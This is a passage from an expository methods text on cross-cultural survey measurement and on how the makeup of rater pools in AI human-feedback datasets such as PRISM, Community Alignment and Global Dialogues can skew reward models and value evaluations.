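The traditional safeguard is back-translation. One translator translates the English questionnaire into Hausa, for example, and another who has not seen the original translates it back. Researchers then compare the two English versions. This lets people who read no Hausa notice a missing "not" or a skipped answer option, but it favours literal translation. A word-for-word translation of "Do you often feel blue?" can produce a perfect match in English even if respondents think the question is about a colour. A better translation that asks about a heavy heart comes back as a different sentence and looks like a mistake. A skilled back-translator may also hide faults by guessing what clumsy Hausa wording was meant to say and correcting it in the English.

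Many large surveys, including the European Social Survey, use team translation. Two translators work separately and then review their versions with someone who knows the purpose of each question. One person settles disagreements, and the team writes down its reasons. Interviewers then pretest the questionnaire in cognitive interviews with people like the eventual respondents.

Pretesting can reveal problems that better wording will not solve, because people may understand a term differently even when its translation matches the dictionary. Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Comparative Research*, describe a study of a question about how proud people are of their country's social security system. The statistics suggested that the answers were not comparable, and follow-up questions showed that people in different countries understood "social security system" differently. Similarly,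 people in some cultures see happiness as a personal achievement, while people in others see it as closeness to other people.

Team translation produces a written text, which is less useful for languages that people speak at home but seldom read. A survey may have written versions only in English, French or a major regional language, and leave interviewers to translate aloud. The wording may then vary between interviewers and from one house to the next, and nobody keeps a record of it. If 20 interviewers each choose their own word for "helper", the resulting differences in answers will look like differences between interviewers, or between villages if each interviewer works in only one. To avoid this, the team can agree on a spoken version and have one person record it. Interviewers can play the recording to respondents or learn the wording from it, and the team can record some interviews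 to check whether they kept to it.

### Intercepts, loadings and false differences

To check whether a question works the same way in two groups, researchers treat each answer as a sum:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

Researchers want to measure the attitude, which is scaled so that zero is the average across the groups. The intercept is the average answer of people whose attitude is zero, and the loading is how far the answer moves when the attitude rises by one unit. Error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as mishearing the question. With full measurement invariance, the intercept and the loading are the same in every group.

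Suppose people in two countries rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agree that a chatbot should tell users to consult their family. The loading is 0.8 in both countries, but the intercept is 3.0 in country A and 3.5 in country B, because the translator in B chose a gentler verb, closer to "remind" than "tell", which makes the statement easier to agree with. If the average attitude is zero in both countries, the average answer is 3.0 in A and 3.5 in B, and the half-point difference comes entirely from the verb. If the average attitude in B is instead −0.5, the average answer there is 3.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.1, so people in B appear slightly more in favour than people in A even though they are really less in favour.

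Unequal loadings usually distort differences between groups less than unequal intercepts do. If both intercepts were 3.0 but the loading in B were 0.6, the average answer in B would be 2.7 instead of 2.6. *Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups* reports that unequal intercepts distort these differences substantially and unequal loadings only a little.

Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance. Configural invariance, the lowest, means that the questions have the same structure everywhere. For example, answers about consulting family, elders and religious leaders go together in each country. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, which let researchers compare relationships, such as whether the attitude rises with age equally steeply in both countries. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, which researchers need to compare averages safely. Value evaluations compare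 averages or shares, so they need scalar invariance.

Survey data often do not fully pass tests of whether translated questions measure the same thing. In *Comparability of Formative Measures*, Sokolov (2021) tested World Values Survey questions on what people think democracy involves. The questions on liberal ideas of democracy had the same structure across countries and some of the same loadings, but not the same intercepts. The questions on authoritarian ideas did not even have the same structure.

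These tests require several questions about the same attitude. With only one question and a loading of 0.8, researchers cannot tell whether a group's average of 3.5 comes from a high intercept (3.5, with an attitude score of 0) or a favourable attitude (a score of 0.5, with an intercept of 3.1). With four questions, a gap between groups on one stands out if the other three show none. Researchers fit a model that forces all groups to share loadings and intercepts, then check how much worse it fits than a model without that restriction. In large samples, strict significance tests reject the restricted model even when the differences between groups are trivial. A newer method called alignment tolerates small differences between countries and adjusts their scores for large ones. Its developers first suggested that comparisons were usually safe if no more than a fifth of the loadings and intercepts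 differed.

The tests detect questions that are out of line with the others, so they can miss an error that moves every answer in the same direction. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) reports a case from the European Social Survey. During the pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced interviewers with a questionnaire that people completed themselves. Reported trust in other people and in politics fell sharply in those countries and recovered when interviewers returned, while countries that kept interviewers had no such fall. The alignment test did not detect the problem. It classified 6.9% of the loadings and intercepts for trust in other people as unequal in that round, compared with 7.6% in the round before and 11.4% in the round after. A questionnaire can therefore pass the test even when the survey mode has changed the answers. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements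 regardless of their content, is easier to detect if the questionnaire includes reversed statements.

### Personality questions at the door and on the web

The largest comparison of face-to-face and online answers in poorer countries concerns personality. Psychologists often describe personality using the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations* (Laajaj, Macours and colleagues, 2019) brought together 29 surveys, most of them face to face, of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries. It compared their answers with those of 198,356 people in 14 countries who took a personality test on a website that gave instant feedback. Most of the analysis used the same 15 questions, three for each trait.

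If the questions work, answers about the same trait should go together. Laajaj and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by their correlations and compared the loadings with those in a US sample. Their measure was the congruence coefficient:

congruence = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

Here x and y are each question's loadings in the two samples. A value of 1 means the patterns are identical, and patterns with a value of about 0.85 or higher count as fairly similar.

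| Sample | Respondents | Correlation, same trait | Correlation, different traits | Congruence with US pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All surveys with the 15 questions | 54,635 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| World Bank surveys in 14 countries | 40,584 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Same surveys, only people with higher education | 9,747 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Website, same 14 countries | 198,356 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
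| United States | 642 | 0.45 | 0.10 | Benchmark |

All 15 questions fell into the intended groups in only two of the 23 surveys, but in ten of the 14 website samples. In Ghana, congruence was 0.68 in the survey and 0.97 on the website. Sri Lanka was the only country where congruence was lower on the website (0.64) than in the survey (0.71).

The surveys looked this poor even after a correction for acquiescence. Suppose someone gives 5 out of 5 to being relaxed under stress and 4 to getting nervous easily. Answers to opposite statements should average 3, but these average 4.5. Subtracting the extra 1.5 from each leaves 3.5 and 2.5, which describe a slightly calm person. Laajaj and colleagues found 17 cases in which a question correlated negatively with others about the same trait, but only one after they made this correction.

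Since the website users lived in the same countries, national culture is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Translation also seems unlikely to explain most of it. The website offered only English, Spanish, German and Dutch, while many surveys used local languages, but the gap was about as large where the survey used one of the website's languages. In Colombia, for instance, congruence was 0.72 in the survey and 0.97 on the website.

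Schooling does not seem to explain why website users answered so much more consistently than people in the World Bank surveys. Although 81% of website users had higher education, compared with 25% of people in the surveys, restricting the surveys to people with higher education did not improve the results. Schooling still seems to affect how people answer, since people with weaker literacy agreed more often with contradictory statements than others in the same country. Regions with weaker literacy also had lower congruence (about 0.5, against 0.7 in the most literate regions), but this relationship was no longer statistically significant once Laajaj and colleagues allowed for differences between countries.

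Differences between interviewers accounted for 5.3% of the variation in trait scores on average, and up to 25% in some regions. Part of this could reflect differences in the people each interviewer met, but interviewers still accounted for 9% in Kenya and 3% in Colombia when researchers assigned them at random. Laajaj and colleagues also randomly assigned 330 Colombian farmers who had finished primary school to answer an interviewer or fill in a paper form. Every measure of consistency was slightly better on paper, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and even the paper answers were less consistent than those on the website. An experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate effect, but the absence of an interviewer probably does not fully explain why the website answers were more consistent.

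The remaining explanation is self-selection. People who look for a personality test online are likely to be curious about themselves and to answer carefully because they want an accurate result, whereas villagers answer because a stranger has come to the door. Laajaj and colleagues suggest that differences in interest may contribute, but they cannot test this with their data.

A developer who judged feedback by its internal consistency would prefer the website sample, but that consistency may reflect the kind of person who volunteers, and it is no evidence that other people have the same preferences. Relying on the survey answers would also be risky. In 10 of the 14 countries, conscientiousness did not significantly predict income, although it does in the United States. This is more likely to reflect bad measurement than a lower financial return to being organised in poorer countries, because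 conscientiousness had the most questions that ended up in the wrong group.

Later results are more encouraging. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* (2022) describes a study of large, nearly representative samples from 19 countries, where a short Big Five questionnaire had the same structure everywhere and acceptably similar loadings. The intercepts still differed, and the questionnaire was less reliable in countries with lower educational achievement. Researchers can also develop a questionnaire from the local language instead of translating one. The Big Five came from studies of words for personality in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, and *The Khoekhoegowab Personality Inventory* (2021) compares translated versions with a measure developed from a language spoken in Namibia. Local measures may suit their speakers better, but they make it harder to compare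 countries.

### The dispute over the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey has questioned people in about 100 countries since 1981 and is a common source of reference distributions for language models. Much of the argument about its comparability concerns the index of emancipative values, which combines 12 questions about personal independence, equality between women and men, acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality, and having a say in public life. The political scientist Christian Welzel developed the index and uses it to help explain why some countries become democratic.

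In 2015 José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the survey's main value indices and concluded that they were not comparable across countries. The survey methodologist Maksim Rudnev had attempted a similar test, but he reported in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016) that the models never reached a solution because the countries' answers differed so much. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, also found that the index was not comparable across countries and cultural zones, and that it mixed several kinds of value. One part of the index, the questions about divorce, abortion and homosexuality, passed a more tolerant test.

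Welzel and his colleague Ronald Inglehart (2016) question the standard itself in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*. They argue that a country's average can be meaningful even if answers to the different questions don't correlate within each country. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, which a researcher can measure by adding up beer, wine and spirits even if beer drinkers don't drink wine. Methodologists call this a formative measure, because its parts make up the total. They call a measure reflective if one underlying attitude produces all the answers. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel objects that demanding internal coherence leads scholars to discard indices that are strongly linked to what they should predict. Sokolov counters that emancipative values are better understood as an underlying attitude, in which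 case the ordinary tests apply.

Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *Non-invariance?*, later argued mathematically that many tests fail because of the limits of answer scales. Suppose 5% of people in a country accept homosexuality, 20% accept divorce, and everyone who accepts homosexuality also accepts divorce. This is the strongest link possible with those shares, but the correlation is only 0.46. If the shares were 45% and 60%, and everyone who accepted homosexuality still accepted divorce, the correlation would be 0.74. The loadings would therefore differ between the two countries even if everyone understood both questions identically. Zhirkov and Welzel (2024), in *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research*, report this pattern in real answers about sexual freedom, where averages near the end of a scale went with little variation and weak loadings.

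This is a good reason not to treat every failed test as proof of misunderstanding, but it does not show that people understood the questions alike. Leitgöb and colleagues review research that includes several cases where a failed test coincided with real differences in how people understood the words.

Meuleman and colleagues (2022) object in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that checking an index against outside facts already assumes that its scores are comparable. Such a check could be misleading for this index. Three of its 12 questions are statements favouring men, such as that men make better political leaders than women, and agreement lowers the score. If people with less schooling agree more readily with any statement (acquiescence), countries with less schooling will score lower. Many of those countries are also less democratic, so the index would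 correlate with democracy partly because of acquiescence. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) maintain in their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, that the standard signs of non-invariance are products of arithmetic, but acquiescence would still be a problem if they were right.

Bratt tested how much the choice of method matters, using European Social Survey data from 546,954 people in 39 countries. Simple country averages of the trust questions correlated at 0.98 or higher with scores from the alignment method, even though up to 41% of the loadings and intercepts for political trust differed between countries. Random errors largely cancel out in averages, so an imperfect set of questions can still rank countries well. But the averages understated the margin of error, and the two methods sometimes showed different changes over time. For political trust in Belgium, their correlation across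 survey rounds was only 0.79. The overall match between the two methods may also not extend to countries where many people have little schooling and interviewers translate aloud.

How strict the standard should be depends on how the results will be used. *The mismeasure of culture* (2025) traces invariance testing to concerns about fairness in important decisions about individuals, where a few points can decide whether someone gets a place, and argues that it rarely suits comparisons of whole societies. A ranking of 90 countries on a broad index can still be useful despite small errors in a few translations. Such errors matter more when a value evaluation finds that a model is 12 points from Kenyan opinion and 17 from Indian opinion on one question. The wording could account for the whole difference, and a single question isn't enough to test whether it does.

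### Described cases as a common yardstick

Anchoring vignettes address the narrower problem of people using the same answer scale differently. Respondents rate their own situation and then short descriptions of other people on the same scale. Because everyone hears the same descriptions, the ratings of them show what each respondent means by a 2 or a 4.

Suppose Hawa and Ruth each rate their say in household decisions as 3 out of 5. They then hear about two women. One chooses what the family eats but needs her husband's permission for any other spending. The other also buys the children's clothes but must ask about anything larger. Hawa, who expects a lot of independence, rates these cases 1 and 2. Ruth, who is used to much less, rates them 4 and 5. Researchers replace Hawa's and Ruth's own ratings with their positions relative to the two cases, which puts Hawa above both and Ruth below both.

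| Own rating | Recoded answer |
|---|---|
| Below the lower case | 1 |
| Equal to the lower case | 2 |
| Between the two cases | 3 |
| Equal to the higher case | 4 |
| Above the higher case | 5 |

Hawa and Ruth both answered 3. Hawa's answer is recoded as 5, the top of the scale, because she placed herself above both of the women described to her. Ruth's is recoded as 1, the bottom, because she placed herself below both. *Bonding, Bridging, and Linking Social Capital and Self-Rated Health among Chinese Adults* uses the same kind of recoding for health, with two described cases and five final categories.

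The method relies on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people apply the same standards to the described cases as to themselves. Ruth might violate this by judging other women more generously than herself. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands each case as describing the same situation. Ruth might violate this by assuming that a woman who buys clothes must be rich.

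Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, tested both assumptions among people aged 50 and over at eight sites in Africa and Asia. About 9,000 people rated five vignettes about difficulty with movement, and a similar number rated vignettes about difficulty with memory and learning. Vignette equivalence failed across countries on both topics. People at the site in Ghana rated the most severe memory vignette 1.8 points worse than the middle one on a five-point scale, while the difference at the Indian site was 0.1 points.

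Some of these failures were more serious than others, since even small differences can be statistically significant in samples this large. On a less strict check, people at all eight sites seemed to understand the movement cases similarly. Within countries, equivalence for the movement cases held in Ghana, Kenya, South Africa and India but failed in Tanzania, Bangladesh, Indonesia and Vietnam, where understanding varied with age, sex or education.

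Testing response consistency requires an independent measure of people's real condition. At the sites in Ghana, South Africa and India, Hirve and colleagues used walking speed, grip strength and tests of memory and verbal fluency. They compared the standards people applied to the vignettes with the standards implied by their self-ratings and test results. The two differed at all three sites, both for movement (293 people) and for memory and learning (373 people). The samples were small, and the result depends on the strong assumption that the tests capture everything relevant about a person's health. Hirve and colleagues nevertheless conclude that researchers should not use these vignettes to correct comparisons between the countries. Earlier studies in Europe and the United States had mixed results.

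In *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues devised a way to check whether people rate themselves and others by the same standards. It needs no physical test, which matters because none can measure how someone feels about a chatbot. Members of an internet panel described and rated their own health, and in a later interview they rated cases that were in fact their own descriptions. If they used the same standards both times, the two ratings should match on average. Researchers could do the same with people's accounts of how much say they have at home.

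Better vignettes may also help. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* (2026) cites evidence that general descriptions break the assumptions less often than descriptions of particular diseases. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, found that people could tell levels of health apart more easily from pictures than from text. Pictures would also suit people who cannot read, although a drawing of a house or a woman's clothes can suggest wealth or religion.

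Vignettes work less well for values than for circumstances. If respondents rate how respectful it is for a chatbot to send Amina to her family, one person may give a 2 and another a 5 because they disagree about respect. Recoding their other answers based on these ratings would treat the disagreement as a difference in scale use and remove part of what the researchers wanted to measure.

Asking people to choose between two chatbot answers avoids this. If a rater's score for each answer is a + λv, where a is the rater's habit of scoring high or low and v is how much the rater likes the answer, the difference between the scores is

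(a + λv₁) − (a + λv₂) = λ(v₁ − v₂)

When people choose between two answers, a generous rater and a harsh one with the same preferences will make the same choice, because their rating habits cancel out. Translation errors cancel out only if they affect both answers equally. If a machine translates a tactful answer stiffly and a blunt one well, people may choose the blunt one because it is the only one that sounds natural.

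## Who answers in the human feedback used for AI

Asking people to choose between two chatbot answers removes the effect of differences in how generously they rate, but the result still depends on who chooses. Developers keep most of the feedback used for their commercial models private, so the evidence on who gives it comes largely from public datasets.

PRISM is one of the best documented feedback datasets. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* how they surveyed 1,500 people about their backgrounds and values, then had them talk to 21 language models on subjects of their choice, producing 8,011 conversations. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe Meta's larger Community Alignment dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism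 In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They report that 3,603 paid annotators in five countries made 233,319 comparisons, each time picking the best of four answers.

*Global Dialogues*, from the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, is closer to an opinion survey. It describes online sessions in which people around the world discuss AI, and the nonprofit wants developers to use the results. Hadfield, who works for the nonprofit, and Konya (2026) audited the first seven rounds in *The Global Representativeness Index*. Researchers also use public chat logs such as LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) audited a sample of these conversations in *Whose Facts Count?* and link them to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two unnamed models. By contrast, interviewers conducted the United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* mostly by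 phone.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | Global Dialogues | LMSYS-Chat-1M | UNDP survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame | Prolific, a website for paid online studies | Workers hired through a data-labelling company | Prolific | Visitors to a chatbot website | Phone numbers, some random; web panels in two countries |
| Size | 1,500 people living in 38 countries | 3,603 people in 5 countries | 971 to 1,280 people a round in about 55 to 65 countries | About a million conversations | About 1,000 people in each of 21 countries |
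| Languages | English | English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, with English instructions | Seven | Any, but mostly English | Not reported |
| Schooling | Recorded; leans educated | 74% to 82% finished post-secondary education, depending on the country | No quota reported | Not recorded | Quotas |
| Mode and device | Web interface | Web interface | Live web platform | Web interface | Phone in 19 countries, web in 2 |
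| Form of answer | Score for each answer, from 1 to 100 | Best of four answers | Written opinions and votes on other people's | Conversations only, no votes | Replies to survey questions |
| Balancing | Age, ethnicity and gender in the UK and US; quotas by region elsewhere | Age, gender and ethnicity, in a subset of 2,215 | World region, plus sex and country where Prolific has many members | None | Age, gender and education |
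| Declared target population | UK and US adults, and a wide mix of others | Users of generative AI in each country | The global public | None | National populations |

### Filters beyond internet access

The web collections leave out everyone who is offline and many people who are online. Zhang and colleagues wanted annotators who resembled each country's users of generative AI in age, gender, ethnicity and education, so they gave the labelling company target shares. But the company required some English, because the instructions were in English and annotators had to explain some of their choices in English so that managers could check their work. A shopkeeper in Lucknow who talks to a chatbot in Hindi every day but reads no English could not have taken part, despite belonging to the target population.

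The English requirement probably helps explain who answered. In India, 82% of annotators had completed post-secondary education, compared with 77% in the United States, although most Indian adults have not. Only 15% of the Indian annotators had stopped at secondary school or earlier. Men made up 69% of the Indian group, and people aged 18 to 34 made up 74%.

Zhang and colleagues ran a second round of recruitment aimed at the groups they had missed, then selected subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Education was the hardest characteristic to balance, and they left it out of the selection. The Indian subset is 54% male, but only 22% of its members ended their education at secondary school or earlier. The researchers warn users of the data not to treat the subsets as fully representative.

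The task excluded more people. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff had to help them by live video call. The project also removed more than 350 annotators who failed repeated quality checks. Some checks tested for carelessness, for example by offering one relevant answer among several absurd ones. Others assessed the written explanations, so a Hindi speaker with weak English could have failed regardless of how good their choices were.

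PRISM also required English, and its participants were unusually familiar with language models. In late 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots than do now, 84% of them had already used a language model, directly or inside another product, and only 10% said they were not familiar with language models at all.

Participants' education can differ by language even on a single platform. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes an experiment on how well chatbots correct false beliefs, with 100 Prolific participants in each of three languages. The Chinese speakers were the most educated on average, followed by the German speakers and then the English speakers. The English speakers all lived in the United States, while the others could live anywhere. All instructions were in English, so the Chinese and German speakers had to read two languages, which may partly explain why they were more educated.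 The Chinese speakers also had to copy out a line of classical poetry by hand to show that they were not bots.

A hundred people per language is too few to measure the gaps precisely, but the gaps make feedback hard to interpret. If Chinese raters score a model lower than English raters do, the model may write worse Chinese, or the Chinese raters may be more critical because they have more schooling. The study also examined how models answer in Hindi and Yoruba, but its experiment with people included neither language.

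### Many countries, few people in each

A survey can cover many countries and still reach a narrow range of people in each. Global Dialogues averages about 1,075 participants from 59 countries per round, or about 18 per country. Even if those 18 were a perfect random sample, the margin of error for one country would be about plus or minus 23 percentage points. With 1,192 people, the Indian part of Community Alignment would have a margin of under 3 points by the same formula, but the formula does not account for the bias from recruiting mostly young, highly educated men.

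Recent collections by OpenAI are about as large as a round of Global Dialogues. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people to gather views on how OpenAI's models should behave. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had compared the views of more than 1,000 people worldwide with its Model Spec, the document that sets out this behaviour. Its CoVal dataset, described on its alignment blog, started from about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, who ranked answers and proposed criteria for what a good answer should do or avoid. The written criteria show the reasons for a choice, but the sample averages only about 53 people per country, which gives a margin of error of at least 13 percentage points for an average country.

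Hadfield and Konya measure how closely a sample matches the world's population. They sort people into groups and compare each group's share of the sample with its share of the population, using the same distance measure as value evaluations. They then subtract the distance from 1, so a score of 1 means a perfect match. For Global Dialogues, the average score over seven rounds falls as the groups become finer.

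| Groups compared | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 |
| Continent | 0.83 |
| World region | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.60 |
| Country and urban or rural residence | 0.42 |
| Country, gender and age | 0.34 |

Some of this drop is unavoidable, because 1,000 people cannot fill 2,699 combinations of country, gender and age. But a perfectly planned sample of that size would still score 0.79, more than twice the actual figure. For urban and rural residence, the best possible score is 0.95, so the sample's size explains very little of the shortfall. Hadfield and Konya attribute it to online surveys reaching too few rural people.

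The recruitment method helps explain why the sample matches the world's population much more closely by continent than by country. According to *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study on Prolific's own website, each world region receives places in proportion to its population. Prolific also divides the places by sex and country in regions where it has many members, but in regions where it has few, anyone can take a place on a first-come, first-served basis. Such a region can therefore meet its quota with people from the countries where Prolific is best known.

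Weighting could correct the known imbalances, but it would make estimates much less precise. On average, a round of Global Dialogues has an effective sample size of 189 after weighting by country, gender and age, which would give a worldwide percentage a margin of error of about 7 points. Weighting instead by country and urban or rural residence gives an effective sample size of about 96, and the margin would be about 10 points. These figures are too favourable because the calculation leaves out groups that had no respondents.

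The index does not compare schooling, so a sample made up only of university graduates could score a perfect 1. The Collective Intelligence Project has nonetheless described a round as a "stratified representative sample", which readers may take to cover more than geography. One result Banks cites is that about half of people use AI daily by choice. If that were true of the whole world, where 76% of people are online, two-thirds of internet users would have to use AI every day. More plausibly, people who join an online research panel use AI more than others do.

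### What chat logs capture

Chat logs require no recruitment, since they record what people type without being asked to join a study. They are also cheap and very large. However, they cover only people who visited a particular website and kept using it.

Zahra and colleagues drew 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that 458 (76.3%) were in English, although English speakers make up an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Chinese accounted for 11, Spanish for 10, and Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian for one each.

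People do not always write to chatbots in their own language. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied 54,841 users of Microsoft's free chatbot in 227 countries and territories in 2024. They found far more English in Asia and Africa than the languages spoken there would predict, and the languages that models handled badly were especially rare. Some of the English in the Arena logs may therefore come from people who would rather have written in Hindi or Arabic. Counting them as English speakers makes the users look less diverse than they are, but their messages still provide no evidence about what makes a good answer in Hindi or Arabic.

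The Microsoft logs also contain a larger share of schoolwork in poorer countries, and schoolwork was the most common use in two-thirds of all countries. Daepp and Slaughter included only people with at least five conversations, to exclude those who had tried the chatbot once. A developer who used such logs to represent a low-income country would therefore be learning mainly about regular users, many of them students. Weighting could not correct this if the logs, like those from the Arena, do not record who the users are.

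Different sources of feedback can produce different rankings of models. Kirk and colleagues used the same method to rank models on PRISM data and on Chatbot Arena votes. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and some open models, such as Zephyr, did better. PRISM participants differed from Arena visitors, but they also talked more about religion, politics and relationships and less about programming, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in rankings came from who gave the feedback.

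### The UNDP survey by phone

From November 2024 to January 2025, the polling company GeoPoll surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries for UNDP. It reached them by phone in 19 countries, including Bangladesh, Comoros, Nigeria and Pakistan, and through web panels in Germany and the United States. People who could not read or had no internet connection could take part by phone, but they could not take part in any of the chatbot collections.

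In some countries GeoPoll dialled random numbers and used quotas for age, gender and education. With an education quota, interviewers keep calling until enough people with little schooling have answered. This takes more calls but avoids heavy weighting, which would make a small group represent a much larger one. People with little schooling who own a phone and talk to a stranger may still differ from those who do neither. UNDP calls the data nationally representative on the basis of the quotas, without evidence about the people the calls never reached.

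Comparisons between countries also need care because the survey mode differed between them. In the Nigerian experiment, people agreed with statements much more often by phone than in person. A similar difference between phone and web could make Nigerians look more enthusiastic about AI than Americans even if their opinions are the same.

The UNDP survey measures attitudes to AI, so nobody can fit a reward model to it, but it could help developers check a pool of raters. For example, a developer could ask its Nigerian raters a few of the UNDP questions before they start work. If their answers differed greatly from the phone sample's, the developer would know that the pool was unusual, though part of the gap could come from the survey mode.

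### How a missing group changes a reward model

Suppose that 32% of a country's people are online, and that 60% of online people and 40% of offline people prefer answer A to answer B. Then 0.32 × 60 + 0.68 × 40 = 46.4% of the whole population prefers A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting difference between A's score and B's is ln(0.60/0.40), or +0.41, for web raters and ln(0.464/0.536), or −0.14, for the whole population. A reward model trained on web raters' answers therefore scores A above B, although most people in the country prefer B.

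Training can then turn a modest error into a large one. Developers usually reward a language model for high scores and penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best solution is

new odds of A over B = original odds × exp(score gap / β)

If the model originally gave each answer equally often and β is 0.1, the web raters' gap of +0.41 makes it give answer A about 98% of the time, whereas the population's gap of −0.14 would have made it give A about 19% of the time.

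In this example, the preferred answer changes only where fewer than half of people are online. At the worldwide figure of 76%, web raters would correctly show that most people prefer A, but their gap would be twice the true gap of +0.21.

Adding a few offline raters makes little difference unless the developer gives them extra weight. If 50 of 1,000 raters were offline and each rater made one comparison, 59% of the choices would favour A and the gap would be +0.36. When fitting the model, the developer could count each offline choice 13.6 times and each online choice about a third of a time. This would give the correct gap on average, but the effective sample size would be only about 107. The margin of error around 46.4% would be more than 9 points, too wide to show which answer the majority prefers.

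The error can also spread to prompts that no rater saw. If web raters often prefer answers that leave a decision to the individual, the reward model may learn to favour such answers in general, including on questions about marriage or debt.

Leaving people out of the data also leaves out the questions they would ask. In PRISM, women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. Most topics came up among people of many backgrounds, so the differences were moderate. But everyone in PRISM was online and spoke English, so the dataset cannot show what a farmer who speaks only Hausa would have asked.

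Even a well-chosen group of raters may not find an answer they like among those offered. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models on everyday prompts and classified the answers on two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to personal autonomy. When a model generated four answers separately, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and an answer stressing security 30% of the time. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised those shares to 60% and 53%.

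Zhang and colleagues then trained models to favour particular values, using PRISM prompts and an AI judge in place of human raters. Models trained on ordinary sets of answers seldom reflected the chosen values much more than the originals did. With the more varied sets, most of the trained models won about 70% to 90% of comparisons with the originals. The same AI judge chose the training answers and assessed the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn from varied answers but not that human raters would be more satisfied. It does imply that money spent on reaching villagers would be partly wasted if all the answers they heard came from the same narrow range.

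### Disagreement behind the average

A perfectly representative sample would correct the sign in the example, but the resulting gap of −0.14 would mean only that 46.4% of choices favour A. We still couldn't tell whether everyone is nearly indifferent or two large groups hold firm and opposite views. A single default answer would do little harm if people were indifferent, but if they were firmly divided, a model that gave B 81% of the time would usually disappoint nearly half the country. In that case, it might do better to present both answers or ask the user.

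To distinguish between these cases, researchers need several people's choices on the same prompt, and ideally repeated choices by the same people. Community Alignment has at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts. PRISM participants mostly wrote their own prompts, but some asked almost the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked about whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people still preferred different answers to the same question, so differences in topic do not fully explain the disagreement in ratings.

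A separate survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests that much of the disagreement lies within countries. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the five countries, matched to the population by age, gender, education and region. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. On the two value dimensions, preferences varied widely within every country but differed little between countries. The 21 models' English-language answers matched the values of only 41% of respondents.

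If this is true more generally, surveying similar web users in a sixth country would add less variety than reaching different people in the first five. But the survey may understate differences between countries, because people who complete written surveys could be more alike across countries than the general populations are. Half of the Indian respondents chose to read the prompts in English, which suggests that they were not typical of India even though the sample was matched on education.

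Kirk and colleagues examined who is worse off when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew small groups from PRISM's US sample, let each group pick its favourite model, and checked how highly other participants had rated that model. Models picked by 100 men generally suited the whole sample less well than models picked by 100 people of both sexes. Models picked by 100 white people did slightly better for the whole sample than those picked by a representative 100, but worse for non-white people. Even the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with up to three others.

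### The builders' replies

Most of the published evidence about the weaknesses of these datasets comes from the people who built them. They also argue that the new datasets are much better than the old ones. Zhang and colleagues compare their dataset, Community Alignment, with an influential one from Anthropic, which has about 169,000 comparisons by 115 people, all in English. Just 28 of those people made most of the choices. Community Alignment has about 30 times as many annotators, and 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English. Anthropic's dataset also does not record which person made which choice, so nobody can reweight it or look for disagreement between annotators. These are large gains for online speakers of Hindi or Portuguese, but they do not help people who are offline or cannot read.

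Builders also point to speed. According to Banks, a round of Global Dialogues takes one to two weeks, compared with three to six months for traditional global research. Prolific has an interest in the comparison because it sells the faster service, but a delay of several months is still a problem when developers replace their models so often. The delay matters less for lasting questions, such as whether an assistant should tell a young woman to consult her family before taking a job in the city. A developer could put those questions to a full population sample every few years and use quick web rounds to judge particular models.

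Respected surveys do not represent the world perfectly either. The World Values Survey averages 0.20 on the index for country, gender and age, below the 0.34 for Global Dialogues, because each of its waves covers fewer countries. But it interviews far more people in each country, and its effective sample size is about 5,700, compared with 189 for Global Dialogues. Afrobarometer scores 0.53 when Hadfield and Konya compare it only with the countries it covers. Global Dialogues can therefore reasonably claim geographic breadth, but the older surveys provide much better evidence about any one country.

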